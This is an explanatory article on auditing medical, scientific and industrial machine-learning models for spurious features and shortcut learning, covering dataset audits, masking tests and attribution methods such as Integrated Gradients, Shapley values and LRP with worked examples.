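# Finding spurious features in medical, scientific and industrial models with explanation methods

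## What spurious features are and why test scores miss them

A machine-learning model learns to predict a label, such as "diseased" or "healthy", from examples that people have labelled. The model can learn to rely on anything in those examples that correlates with the label. A spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the label in the collected data but is not a valid reason for the prediction, and that may stop predicting the label elsewhere. Explanation methods estimate which properties of an input a model's output depends on, so they can be used to find spurious features in a model that already seems to work.

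Suppose a hospital collects photographs of skin, half from people with some disease and half from healthy people. Pen marks appear on the skin in 90% of the diseased images and 10% of the healthy ones. Suppose also that a model learns to answer "diseased" if there is ink and "healthy" if there is none. The accuracy of this rule is (*a* + 1 − *b*)/2, where *a* and *b* are the shares of diseased and healthy images with ink, so the accuracy does not depend on how the disease looks.

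| Source of the test images | Diseased images with ink (*a*) | Healthy images with ink (*b*) | Accuracy of the ink rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same hospital | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| A clinic where ink is independent of disease | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| A clinic where the association runs the other way | 10% | 90% | 10% |

At the hospital that supplied the images, the ink rule is right nine times out of ten, so overall accuracy can't distinguish it from a model that examines the skin itself and is right just as often. The difference would show up in the one image in ten where ink and disease disagree (diseased without ink, or healthy with it), because the ink rule gets all of those wrong. Its worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the subgroup where a model does worst, is therefore zero.

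### The vocabulary

The ink is the spurious feature. The rule "ink means disease" is a shortcut, which is a learned decision rule that relies on a spurious feature. The two are different because a dataset can contain a spurious feature that a particular model ignores. An artifact is a visible or measurable trace of how people collected the data, such as a ruler, a text label, a scanner's colour tint or sensor noise. Many spurious features are artifacts, but the water behind a photographed duck is not, and it can also mislead a bird classifier.

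"Confounder" is used in two senses. In causal analysis, it means a common cause of two things, which makes them correlated although neither causes the other. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, found a likely example in a model that predicts low haemoglobin from photographs of the eye. Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted probability of low haemoglobin. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and the model's prediction of female sex also rose with eyeliner. This suggests that sex is the confounder and eyeliner the spurious feature. The paper, however, uses "confounder" for the spurious feature, the make-up, as many machine-learning papers would.

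Steinmann and colleagues (2024) try to unify the field's terms in their survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. They recommend using "confounder" only in its causal sense. They define a task as a mapping from input features to a target, where some of the features are relevant to solving the task as intended. A correlation between the target and any other input feature is spurious, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation.

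Whether a feature is spurious does not depend on how strongly it correlates with the label. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye and colleagues, 2024) differs on this point, since its formal definition requires a spurious attribute to be non-predictive of the label. Steinmann and colleagues object that a spurious correlation can be perfect, and they seem to be right. If every diseased image had ink on it and no healthy one did, the ink would still be the wrong basis for a diagnosis.

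A spurious correlation can exist in the world or come from how the data was collected. Waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do, so the correlation between waterbirds and water would show up in any representative sample. A photographer's signature that occurs only on the waterbird pictures comes from how the pictures were collected, and more careful collection could remove it.

All of this depends on which features are relevant, and the data alone do not settle that. If the task were to classify the bird's habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) surveys how 287 machine-learning papers use the term "spurious". In 44% of the papers, a correlation counted as spurious because it fails to generalise, in 36% because it is irrelevant to the task, in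 28% because it does harm and in 18% because a human would not use it (a paper could give several reasons). Only 4% used the textbook statistical meaning, a correlation that is not causal.

The textbook meaning of "spurious" would be a poor guide for an audit. Tidal range and the brightness of the night predict each other well because the phase of the moon drives both, and a model that used this correlation might work fine. Bell and Wang conclude that whether a correlation counts as spurious usually depends on what a developer or user wants from the model. The word therefore has no definite meaning for an auditor until someone states the task and where the model will have to work.

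A model shows the Clever Hans effect when it gives right answers for a wrong reason. Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a foot. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reports that when he showed the horse cards with numbers on them, 98% of the answers were correct if the questioner knew the number, but only 8% were if nobody present knew it. With large blinders on, Hans was right in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he could not. He was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head that questioners made unintentionally when the taps reached the right number. Earlier tests with smaller blinders had given unclear results, possibly because the horse peered round the edge, and several observers had concluded from such tests that he needed no visual cue.

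### Unrelated features, features in the wrong role, and unfamiliar ones

A feature that an audit finds in a model may have no link to the task. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) describes a prize-winning image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright watermark on the photographs. A reviewer can reject this feature without knowing anything about horses.

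Medical data more often contain features that are medically meaningful but unsuitable for making the diagnosis. In a pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors may insert a tube, called a chest drain, to let it out. The tube is conspicuous on an X-ray and is excellent evidence that the patient has or had a pneumothorax. But it is there because a doctor has already made the diagnosis, and the patients who would benefit most from an automatic warning don't have a tube yet.

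*Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) cites earlier work in which more than 70% of the pneumothorax cases contained a tube and the model's sensitivity (the share of true cases it finds) dropped by 13.2% on data without tubes. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) likewise reports worse performance on two public X-ray collections when images with tubes were excluded. Researchers still use chest tubes as a test case. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes training data built so that 75% of the pneumothorax images contain one, as in the pen-mark example but with real images.

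A surgeon's ink beside a mole works in the same way, since a doctor may have drawn it because the mole looked suspicious. The disease, or the suspicion of it, leads to the mark, and the model infers the cause from the effect, so no confounder is needed.

A feature can also be valid without the expert recognising it. In the study by Lang and colleagues, a generative model redrew each photograph with one visual attribute made stronger or weaker, and the researchers measured how the classifier's output changed. The specialists who reviewed the results already knew some of the attributes, such as the spokes that a cataract forms in the lens. They had not known that paler eyelid margins raised the predicted probability of a high HbA1c, a blood test result that indicates poor control of blood sugar. They suggested that the paleness might reflect changes in the eyelid's oil glands, since disease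 of these glands is more common in people with diabetes, but the study did not test this hypothesis. An auditor who rejected every unfamiliar feature would have rejected this one too, although finding such features is one reason to train these models. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, make a similar point about medicine, where people may want a model to do better than the human rule rather than copy it.

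A feature may be spurious even when it is familiar anatomy. The same HbA1c model gave a lower probability of poor blood sugar control to eyes with a thick corneal arcus, a ring at the edge of the cornea that comes with age. This is odd, because HbA1c tends to rise with age. Lang and colleagues found that the photographs came from a screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remain tend to be healthier. If their explanation is right, the ring predicts better blood sugar control because sicker patients had left the programme, and it might well mislead the model in an ordinary clinic.

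### Why a random split preserves the association

Developers usually divide the collected data at random into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, on which they measure its accuracy. This reveals whether a model has merely memorised its training examples, but not whether it relies on the ink. If 90% of the diseased images carry ink, about 90% of any large random selection of them will too. With 1,000 diseased images in the test set, the share will be between roughly 88% and 92% in 95 out of 100 splits. Collecting ten times as many images in the same way only brings the share closer to 90%. Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026), in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, count random splits among the causes of the problem, since both sets contain the same biases and the score hides the model's reliance on them.

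In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve this in at least three ways, by using shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or location. All three also work on new pictures with the same layout, so testing on such pictures cannot show which one the network has learned. When the researchers moved the objects to other positions, accuracy fell to the level of guessing because the network had learned location.

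Nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the intended solution, and training reinforces any rule that reduces the error. Steinmann and colleagues add that models tend to favour a shortcut when it is easier to learn than the relevant features, or when the relevant features are noisier. A pen mark is dark and sharp-edged and looks much the same in every photograph, while early signs of a skin disease may be faint and differ from person to person. A model that uses both will usually have a lower training loss than one that uses the skin alone, so training favours using the ink even when the model has learned a good deal about the disease.

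A test set in which ink and disease are not correlated would reveal this problem, but somebody has to suspect the ink before they can build one. Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues screened 173 papers and analysed 37 closely for their review, *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, and found that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report on them.

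### What an explanation can establish

Many of the models that auditors examine are neural networks. An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, one or a few for each pixel, and passes through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies numbers from the layer before it by adjustable weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the unit's activation. Activations in the early layers tend to depend on edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into textures, shapes and parts of objects. The last layer produces a score for each label. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labels.

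Developers don't specify which features a neural network forms. In older systems, as Bell and Wang describe, developers wrote code for the features they considered relevant, and anyone could read their assumptions in the code. In a neural network, the corresponding choices are spread over a very large number of weights, and reading the weights one by one would not reveal a rule about ink.

An attribution is a score for how much each input feature, here each pixel, contributed to one prediction. Methods differ in how they calculate these scores. A heatmap shows the scores as colours over the image. If the model is using the ink rule, a faithful heatmap of a marked image will be bright on the pen mark and dark on the skin around it. Samek and Müller point out that, in the extreme case, one such image is enough to expose a faulty classifier, whereas the usual performance measures need a large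 test set.

A heatmap shows which part of an image influences a model, but not which property of that part matters. Brightness over a mole might mean that the model responds to the mole's colour, outline or texture, or to a trace of ink along its border. Lang and colleagues describe this as knowing the "where" without the "what" or the "why", and they generated altered images instead for this reason. Their specialists still could not always describe the change they saw. Pathak and colleagues also warn that attributions can look plausible but mislead readers about the model.

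Even when an explanation is accurate and everyone agrees on what it shows, it establishes only what the model used, not whether the model should have used it. Suppose a heatmap shows that a chest X-ray model recognizes pneumothorax by the drain used to treat it. The model would be useless to a hospital that wants to find undetected cases, because those patients don't have a drain yet. But the drain would be a good clue for an archivist looking for old X-rays of patients who had a pneumothorax. To judge whether the feature is spurious, one has to know how the data came about and what the model is for, which is why the panel in the eye study included social scientists and engineers as well as doctors.

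These limits suggest an order of work for an audit. The auditors first write down the task, list the features that might be spurious and set aside test data in which those features and the label disagree. They then explain individual predictions. Since nobody can look through thousands of heatmaps with equal care, they sort the explanations into groups, which can also reveal features they hadn't listed. If a group of heatmaps shares a bright patch in one corner, that is only grounds for suspicion. The auditors check it by adding, removing or altering the feature and measuring the change in the model's output, much as Pfungst did with his blinders. If the suspicion holds and people who know the task judge the feature illegitimate, the auditors correct the data or the model. Finally, they retest the model on images where the feature and the label disagree, because a corrected model may rely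 on another shortcut.

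## Preparing an audit: suspects, data splits and tests that need no explanation

Before anyone computes a heatmap, the auditors should work with someone who knows the field to list the features that would be valid reasons for the prediction. This is because people who have already seen a heatmap can usually think of a justification for whatever part of the image it highlights.

The auditor's list of valid features should name properties as well as places. Doctors look for glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. One sign of the disease is that the cup, a hollow in the disc, is large relative to the disc. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mask of Truth* that the size of the disc alone is not a sign. An auditor who had listed only "optic disc" would accept a model that merely measured the disc's size.

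Valid evidence can also lie outside the obvious region. On a chest X-ray, an enlarged heart is visible between the lungs, and fluid from an effusion collects around them, so blacking out the lungs may not remove either. Some features, like the pale eyelid margins in the study by Lang and colleagues, will be neither clearly valid nor clearly invalid. Marking these as undecided is better than rejecting them.

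### Comparing the collection records with the label

The next list contains all recorded details of how the data were produced, such as site, device, operator, date, batch, earlier treatment and image size. It also includes missing values, because a doctor's decision not to order a test can be informative. The auditors then tabulate each attribute against the label, as in the pen-mark example.

Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, compute two scores for each attribute. Utility measures how much the attribute tells you about the label. It is the mutual information

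MI(*A*; *Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *A*),

where *A* is the attribute, *Y* is the label and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In the pen-mark example, half the images are diseased, so H(*Y*) is 1 bit. Once you know whether an image has ink, the probability of disease is either 90% or 10%, which leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The ink is therefore worth about 0.53 bits. (Drenkow and colleagues also correct for chance and the number of categories, so their scores are not plain bits.)

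A model normally receives the image without the records, so an attribute is dangerous only if it leaves a trace in the image. To measure this detectability, the researchers train a separate model to predict the attribute from the image and test it on images it has not trained on. If the disease affects how the image looks, they train one such model on diseased images and another on healthy ones. Otherwise the model could predict an attribute such as ink by recognising the disease that usually accompanies it.

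They applied this to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin images, with malignant versus benign as the label:

| Recorded attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

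The original height and width were still detectable after the researchers resized every image to the same dimensions. The original size is probably a proxy for the camera or the clinic.

The utility scores look tiny and can't be compared across datasets. To find out how much they could matter for a model, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial watermark with an adjustable link to the label, trained models on the marked images and then tested them on images where the watermark always indicated the wrong label. They measured the drop in AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. When the watermark's utility matched that of the real year and size attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is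 a worst case, since real attributes are harder to detect than a watermark and their link to the label rarely reverses completely.

Neither score distinguishes spurious features from valid ones. Age, for instance, might be a valid reason to suspect cancer, and auditors have to use the expert's list to decide. But the ranking draws attention to attributes people tend to overlook. The earlier version of the method, *Data AUDIT* (2023), warns that audits may otherwise cover only legally protected categories such as race and sex. When Drenkow and colleagues audited medical notes for stigmatising language, the clinical specialty had a higher utility than either race or sex in two of three tasks.

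Tabulating one attribute at a time can miss combinations, so it is worth training a simple classifier on all the recorded attributes together. Sourget and colleagues predicted five chest conditions from only birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and got AUCs from 0.60 to 0.77 without any image. A larger problem is that tabulation misses attributes that were never recorded. The skin audit, for example, could not have ranked ink or rulers because its attributes did not include them.

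### Holding out whole groups

Holding out whole groups breaks some of the associations that a random split preserves, and which ones depends on the group:

| Group to hold out | What a drop in the score may expose | What can survive the split |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | The model recognises individuals from training | Recording conditions that differ between sick and healthy people |
| Sites | The model relies on a site's scanner, labels or mix of patients | Habits common to all sites, such as inserting chest drains |
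| Machines | The model relies on quirks of particular machines | Sensor or test-rig effects that the machines share |
| Chemical families | The model recognises close relatives of training molecules | Biases in how chemists chose or measured all the compounds |

Auditors have to split the data by the largest unit that could leak information between the training and test sets. If pieces of one bearing recording end up in both sets, the model has already seen the test machine during training. Splitting by site also requires both labels at each site. If every diseased image came from one hospital and every healthy image from another, a held-out hospital would have only one label, and the auditors could not tell whether the model separates disease from health or one hospital from the other.

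The metadata tables also show the cases to reserve for testing, which are those where a suspect and the label disagree. The pen-mark example, with 1,000 diseased and 1,000 healthy images, has 200 such cases. A random test set containing a fifth of the data would include about 40 of them, giving an accuracy estimate with a margin of error of up to 15 percentage points either way. Using all 200 reduces the margin to 7 points. But reserving all 200 leaves the training set with no images on which the ink rule gives the wrong answer, so the next model trained on that data is more likely to learn the rule.

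### Withholding the valid signal

The auditors can also test a model by removing everything on the list of valid reasons from the input. If the model still predicts the label, it must be using something else, or the list is incomplete.

Sourget and colleagues tried this on two kinds of medical image. From PadChest, a collection of more than 160,000 chest X-rays, they kept 93,203 frontal images with usable outlines of the lungs. They looked at pneumonia, pneumothorax, effusion, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue). The other collection, Chákṣu, has 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, taken with three cameras, and includes glaucoma labels and outlines of the optic disc.

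The researchers made five versions of each collection. One had the full images. Two had the lungs or disc blacked out, either along the exact outline or with a rectangular box, and two had everything else blacked out in the same two ways. A lung blacked out along its outline still shows its shape, which the box hides. They trained separate networks on each version and tested them on all five.

On the chest X-rays, every network did well on images masked the same way as its training images. For effusion, the AUCs were between 0.85 and 0.93, whichever part of the image was missing. The lowest AUC for any condition was 0.74, for pneumonia with the whole lung box blacked out. The classifier that used only birth year, sex and beam direction had reached 0.60 for pneumonia, so those three attributes don't account for the result. For all five conditions, networks trained on full images also did better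 on images without lungs than on images with only the lungs. This comparison is weaker evidence, because those networks never trained on masked images and may have failed on some of them only because they were unlike their training images.

The eye images gave a more reassuring result:

| Version used for training and testing | AUC for glaucoma |
|---|---|
| Full image | 0.68 |
| Only the disc, exact outline | 0.78 |
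| Only the disc, box | 0.64 |
| No disc, exact outline | 0.58 |
| No disc, box | 0.44 |

Without the disc, the networks performed close to chance. But the collection is small and even the full images gave a mediocre AUC, so perhaps the networks had too few examples to learn cues outside the disc. A masking test also can't detect when a network uses the right region in the wrong way. When Sourget and colleagues enlarged the masks for one class only, even the smallest enlargement they tried raised the AUC of the disc-only networks to 1.0. This suggests that the networks respond to the size of the disc, which is not a valid sign of glaucoma. But an enlarged mask also includes a ring of the surrounding retina, so size is not the only thing that changed.

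To check whether the chest networks could have found real signs of disease outside the lungs, the researchers showed 75 X-rays with the different maskings to a radiology resident with five years' experience. The images without lungs contained 35 cases of the conditions, and he found 2, one of which was an enlarged heart that was still visible. These images therefore contained little that a doctor could use, although the networks classified such images well. This makes it harder to believe that the networks relied on valid signs of disease, though a network might conceivably detect one that he could not. He was also the only reader, and he found many of the full images difficult without knowing the beam direction.

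In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained networks to detect the disease from recordings with and without the speech. The recordings came from the widely used Pitt corpus, in which people with and without Alzheimer's describe a picture. A network trained on the full recordings reached 97.2% accuracy. The researchers then cut out the speech and joined the silent stretches together, discarding the length of each pause because long pauses might be a real symptom. A network trained on this silence reached 98.9% accuracy.

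Each participant contributed only one recording, so the network could not have succeeded by recognising people from the training set. The difference was in the recording conditions, and splitting the data by participant does not remove it. On silence from a Mandarin collection, accuracy was 57.3%, close to chance. When the researchers removed steady background noise from the silence in the Pitt recordings and equalised the volume, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 63.1%.

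A model can stay accurate after an input is withheld by giving the same answer every time, so its score should be compared with that of a constant answer. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested models that take an X-ray and answer a written question about it. A language model that received only the question scored 55.3% on 2,548 yes-or-no questions, higher than two of the five systems that also received the X-ray. On a subset where every finding was present, it scored 91.8% by answering "yes" nearly every time, and always answering "yes" would have scored 100%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases, removes this advantage. On questions about whether a finding is present, the language model's balanced accuracy was 49.4%, about chance level.

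A model's answers to an empty input can also mislead. When random noise or a photograph of a cat replaced the X-ray, three of the systems that used the X-ray answered only "no", if they answered at all. They therefore kept their correct "no" answers, which made up 25% to 41% of all their correct answers, without using any clue. Lotfinia and colleagues prefer to swap in an X-ray from another patient with the opposite label, which keeps the input realistic. The systems that used the image then changed only 48% to 60% of the answers they had got right.

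Withholding part of the image can also contradict a heatmap. *Deep Learning Analysis of Routine Preoperative Knee Radiographs for Five-Year Prediction* (2026) describes a network that predicts whether patients having one knee replaced will also need the other replaced, using an X-ray of that other knee taken before the surgery. Two attribution methods placed 38% and 56% of their scores on the joint, which took up a quarter of the image, but blacking out the joint lowered the AUC only from 0.837 to 0.800. Blanking leftover text markers made almost no difference, so the signal outside the joint may be anatomical or an artifact that nobody has thought of.

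### Predicting something the data should not contain

Auditors can choose a label for which the input should contain no valid signal, instead of removing the valid signal from the input. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. They used more than 25,000 images from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study of knee disease.

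ZME Science reports that the networks predicted whether patients avoid beans with 63% accuracy and whether they avoid beer with 73%. These figures are hard to interpret without the share of patients who avoid each, since a network that always answers "avoids beer" would be 73% accurate if 73% of patients avoid it. The researchers do say the predictions were not due to "mere chance", according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. The networks also predicted the patient's sex with 98.7% accuracy, the clinical site with 98.2% and race with 92.1%.

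These other predictions suggest how the X-rays could carry information about eating beans. Eating habits differ between regions and groups of people, so a network that can recognise the clinic or the patient's background can guess the diet better than chance. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an account from the researchers' own institution, names differences in X-ray equipment and site markers as likely cues. Beer might also affect the knee through body weight, so an expert has to judge what the X-ray "should not contain".

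The test needs held-out patients because a large network can fit even random numbers on its training data, as *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* notes. The article also notes that the bean predictions came with spurious heatmaps. A heatmap can be produced for any prediction, including one with no valid basis.

### What a positive result leaves open

Most of these tests train a new model on altered data or for a different label. If the new model succeeds, the data contain a usable spurious signal, but the model a hospital wants to deploy may have learned something else. Sourget and colleagues therefore describe their method as a way to evaluate the risk of shortcut learning, and leave it to further analysis to determine whether shortcut learning is present.

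In the speech study, Liu and colleagues trained a network only on the participants' speech and tested it on the interviewers'. It identified the participants with Alzheimer's disease with 83.1% accuracy, against 64.1% for the same experiment in Mandarin. Interviewers may speak differently to someone who is struggling, but that would presumably happen in Mandarin too. Cleaning the full Pitt recordings also reduced accuracy from 97.2% to 82%, while cleaning the Mandarin ones barely changed it (81% to 80.7%). So networks trained on the full, uncleaned Pitt recordings probably rely on the recording conditions.

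Even so, nobody knows which condition it was. The researchers removed noise and equalised volume together, so either noise or volume could be responsible, and the noise might come from the room, the microphone or something else that changed between sessions. The data may also contain several usable signals. Attempts to remove the cues from the knee X-rays had little success, and Hill told Dartmouth Health that a network prevented from learning one cue would learn another it had previously ignored.

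## Explaining single predictions: attribution methods and how to choose one

Let the input *u* be a list of *d* numbers *uᵢ*, one for each pixel or measurement. Let *f*(*u*) be the model's output, usually the score for one label before the network converts its scores into probabilities, and let φᵢ be the attribution of feature *i*.

Auditors first have to decide which output to explain. Samek and Müller point out that asking why a model classified an image as a car is different from asking why it chose "car" over "truck". To answer the second question, auditors can explain the difference between the car and truck scores. An image border that raises both scores equally then gets no attribution.

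A small model shows how the methods differ. Suppose

*f*(*x*, *m*) = *x* + *m* + 2*xm*,

where *x* is a sign of disease and *m* is a marker such as ink, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. An image with neither scores 0, an image with only one of them scores 1, and an image with both scores 4. Two of those 4 points appear only when the disease sign and the marker occur together. Nothing in the model determines which of them deserves the credit for these 2 points, and the methods divide them differently.

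### Gradients and occlusion

The input gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly:

φᵢ = ∂*f*/∂*u*ᵢ

In the example, the gradient for the marker is 1 + 2*x* = 3, and the gradient for the disease sign is 1 + 2*m*, also 3. Software computes the gradients for all pixels in one backward pass, a calculation that runs from the output back to the input. The resulting heatmap often looks speckled. The variant SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by averaging the gradients over several noisy copies of the image.

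Gradients can miss a strong shortcut. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, give the example *f*(*u*) = 1 − e^(−5*u*). As *u* goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 0.993, but the gradient at *u* = 1 is only 0.034. If *u* were the amount of ink on an image, the ink on a heavily marked image would get almost no attribution, because adding a little more would hardly change the output.

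Occlusion makes a large change instead. It covers a patch *P* of the image, usually with grey, and measures the drop in the output:

φ(*P*) = *f*(*u*) − *f*(*u* with *P* covered)

Removing either the marker or the disease sign from the example lowers the output from 4 to 1, so each has an occlusion score of 3. The scores sum to 6, more than the output of 4, because each removal also takes away the 2 points that require both features. Occlusion scores can also be too low. Suppose an X-ray has two text labels and either one is enough to produce the model's prediction. Covering only one label doesn't change the output, so both labels score 0.

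Occlusion needs only the model's outputs, so auditors can use it on a model whose weights they can't see. Its running time depends on the patch size. Covering a 200 × 200 image one pixel at a time takes 40,000 runs of the model, and *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Singh, Sengupta and Lakshminarayanan, 2020) notes that this can take several hours per image. Patches of 10 × 10 pixels need only 400 runs.

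Covering part of an image with a grey patch can reveal a small text label well if the patch is about the right size. It is much worse at revealing a tint, which remains everywhere outside the patch, and it covers only a short piece of a border. The patch can also lower the score just because it is unfamiliar to the model, as with the masked X-rays in the previous section.

### Shapley values and Integrated Gradients

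Two other methods avoid counting the joint points twice. Both compare the image with a baseline input *b*, which represents the absence of the features, and produce attributions that sum exactly to *f*(*u*) − *f*(*b*). This property is called completeness.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. The method starts from the baseline, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, and records how much each switch adds to the output. A feature's Shapley value is its average addition over all possible orders:

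φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over all sets *S* of features that do not include *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the features in *S* have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The fraction is the share of orderings of all the features in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

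With the baseline (0, 0), the marker adds 1 point if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so it gets the average, 2. The disease sign also gets 2, for a total of 4. For the X-ray with two sufficient labels, each label gets half the credit.

The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature, so 20 features require more than a million evaluations. For images, auditors therefore group the pixels into a few regions or sample only some of the orders in which features can be added. Grouping limits the resolution, so a text label and skin in the same region get the same score. Shapley values are more practical for tables of measurements, especially if the model consists of decision trees, for which the TreeSHAP algorithm computes them exactly and quickly.

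Some Shapley software fills in absent features with values that are typical given the features that are present, instead of using a fixed baseline. This can give credit to a feature the model never uses. For example, a model for the pen-mark data from the first section might output 1 for every diseased image and 0 for every healthy one, ignoring the ink. Its average output is 0.5, but its average output on images with ink is 0.9. In a diseased image with ink, the ink therefore gets a Shapley value of 0.2 and the disease 0.3. With a fixed baseline, the ink would get 0. Sarpong and Commey report that researchers disagree about which version is better in general, but the fixed baseline seems the better choice for an audit, because an audit is about what the model computes.

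Integrated Gradients is cheaper. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed fading the baseline gradually into the actual image and averaging the gradients along the way:

φᵢ = (*u*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*u*ᵢ (*b* + α(*u* − *b*)) dα

Here α goes from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the image). In the example with baseline (0, 0), both features equal α at each point along the path, so the marker's gradient is 1 + 2α. Its average between 0 and 1 is 2, the same as the Shapley value. The method also solves the problem of the heavily inked image. The gradients are large early on the path, so the ink gets the full 0.993.

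Software approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend checking that the attributions add up to *f*(*u*) − *f*(*b*), and taking more steps if they don't. This check can detect too few steps but not a badly chosen baseline, since the attributions should add up to that difference for every baseline.

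### What a baseline can hide

If the baseline is instead (0, 1), it contains the marker, and the difference to explain is *f*(1, 1) − *f*(0, 1) = 3. The factor *u*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ is zero for the marker, so Integrated Gradients gives it 0 and gives the disease sign all 3 points. Shapley values do the same, since the marker has the same value in the baseline and the image. The explanation no longer shows the shortcut, although the model and the image are the same as before.

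Both explanations are correct for their baselines. The first compares the image with an unmarked image of healthy skin, (0, 0), and the second compares it with a marked one, (0, 1). Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the baseline is a failure only if researchers don't state their baseline or if they claim that their attribution is the only correct one. For an auditor, though, the second explanation is useless at best and could be misleading, because it would make a model that relies on ink look as if it doesn't.

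This is likely to happen with real images. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline for object recognition because it contains no objects. A black pen mark has the same pixel values as this baseline, so its pixels get an attribution of exactly zero, however much the model relies on them (the skin around the mark may still be highlighted). Samek and Müller mention aeroplane classifiers that relied on padding at the edges of the images, and black padding would also get zero attribution. Sarpong and Commey consider the all-zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images, and for audits they seem to be right.

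The other common baselines hide different features:

| Baseline | Spurious features it can hide |
|---|---|
| Black image | Black ink, black padding |
| White image | White text labels |
| Blurred copy of the image | A tint or a gradual change in brightness, which blurring preserves |
| Average of the training images | A border or label in the same place on most images |

Auditors can also sample many real images as baselines and average the resulting attributions, but the average depends on which images they use. We can apply the example model to the pen-mark data, with *x* = 1 in every diseased image and *x* = 0 in every healthy one. The marker's average attribution is 1.8 if the baselines are healthy images, of which 10% have ink, but 0.3 if they are diseased images, of which 90% have ink.

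It is therefore safest to use at least two baselines that differ in the suspected feature. Outside imaging, the subject may suggest a baseline. For example, *An XAI framework for robust and transparent data-driven wind turbine power curve* (Letzgus and Müller, 2023) uses the lowest measured inputs as the baseline for models of turbine output.

### Passing the score back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and divides it among the units of the previous layer, then divides each unit's share again, until it reaches the pixels. These shares are called relevance. The basic rule is

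*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*a*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *a*ₖ*w*ₖⱼ) *R*ⱼ,

where *R*ⱼ is the relevance of unit *j*, *a*ᵢ is the activation of unit *i* in the layer below, *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight that connects them, and *k* runs over all units that feed into *j*. If *j* has relevance 2 and receives 3 from a unit that responds to ink and 1 from a unit that responds to skin, the ink unit gets 1.5 and the skin unit 0.5. Apart from small corrections, the total stays the same in every layer.

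A denominator near zero would produce huge scores, so one common variant adds a small constant to it. Another variant gives more weight to positive contributions. LRP needs access to every layer and a suitable rule for each type of layer, but it takes only about as much computation as a gradient. It has no explicit baseline, but under the basic rule a pixel with the value 0 still gets no relevance, so LRP may also fail to highlight black ink.

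LRP heatmaps show which pixels count as evidence for a label and which count against it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, put a watermark on photographs of faces, made it bolder on most of the smiling ones, and trained a network to recognise smiles. The heatmaps showed that the network was using the watermark. In one photograph of an unsmiling person with a bold watermark, the mouth counted as evidence for "not smiling" and the watermark counted against it.

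One objection to LRP is that its result can depend on how a network is built and not only on what it computes. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two small networks that give the same output for every input but have different LRP attributions. Sarpong and Commey list LRP as independent of the implementation under its standard rules, but the counterexample makes this hard to accept as a general claim. Auditors should therefore be careful when comparing LRP heatmaps from networks with different designs.

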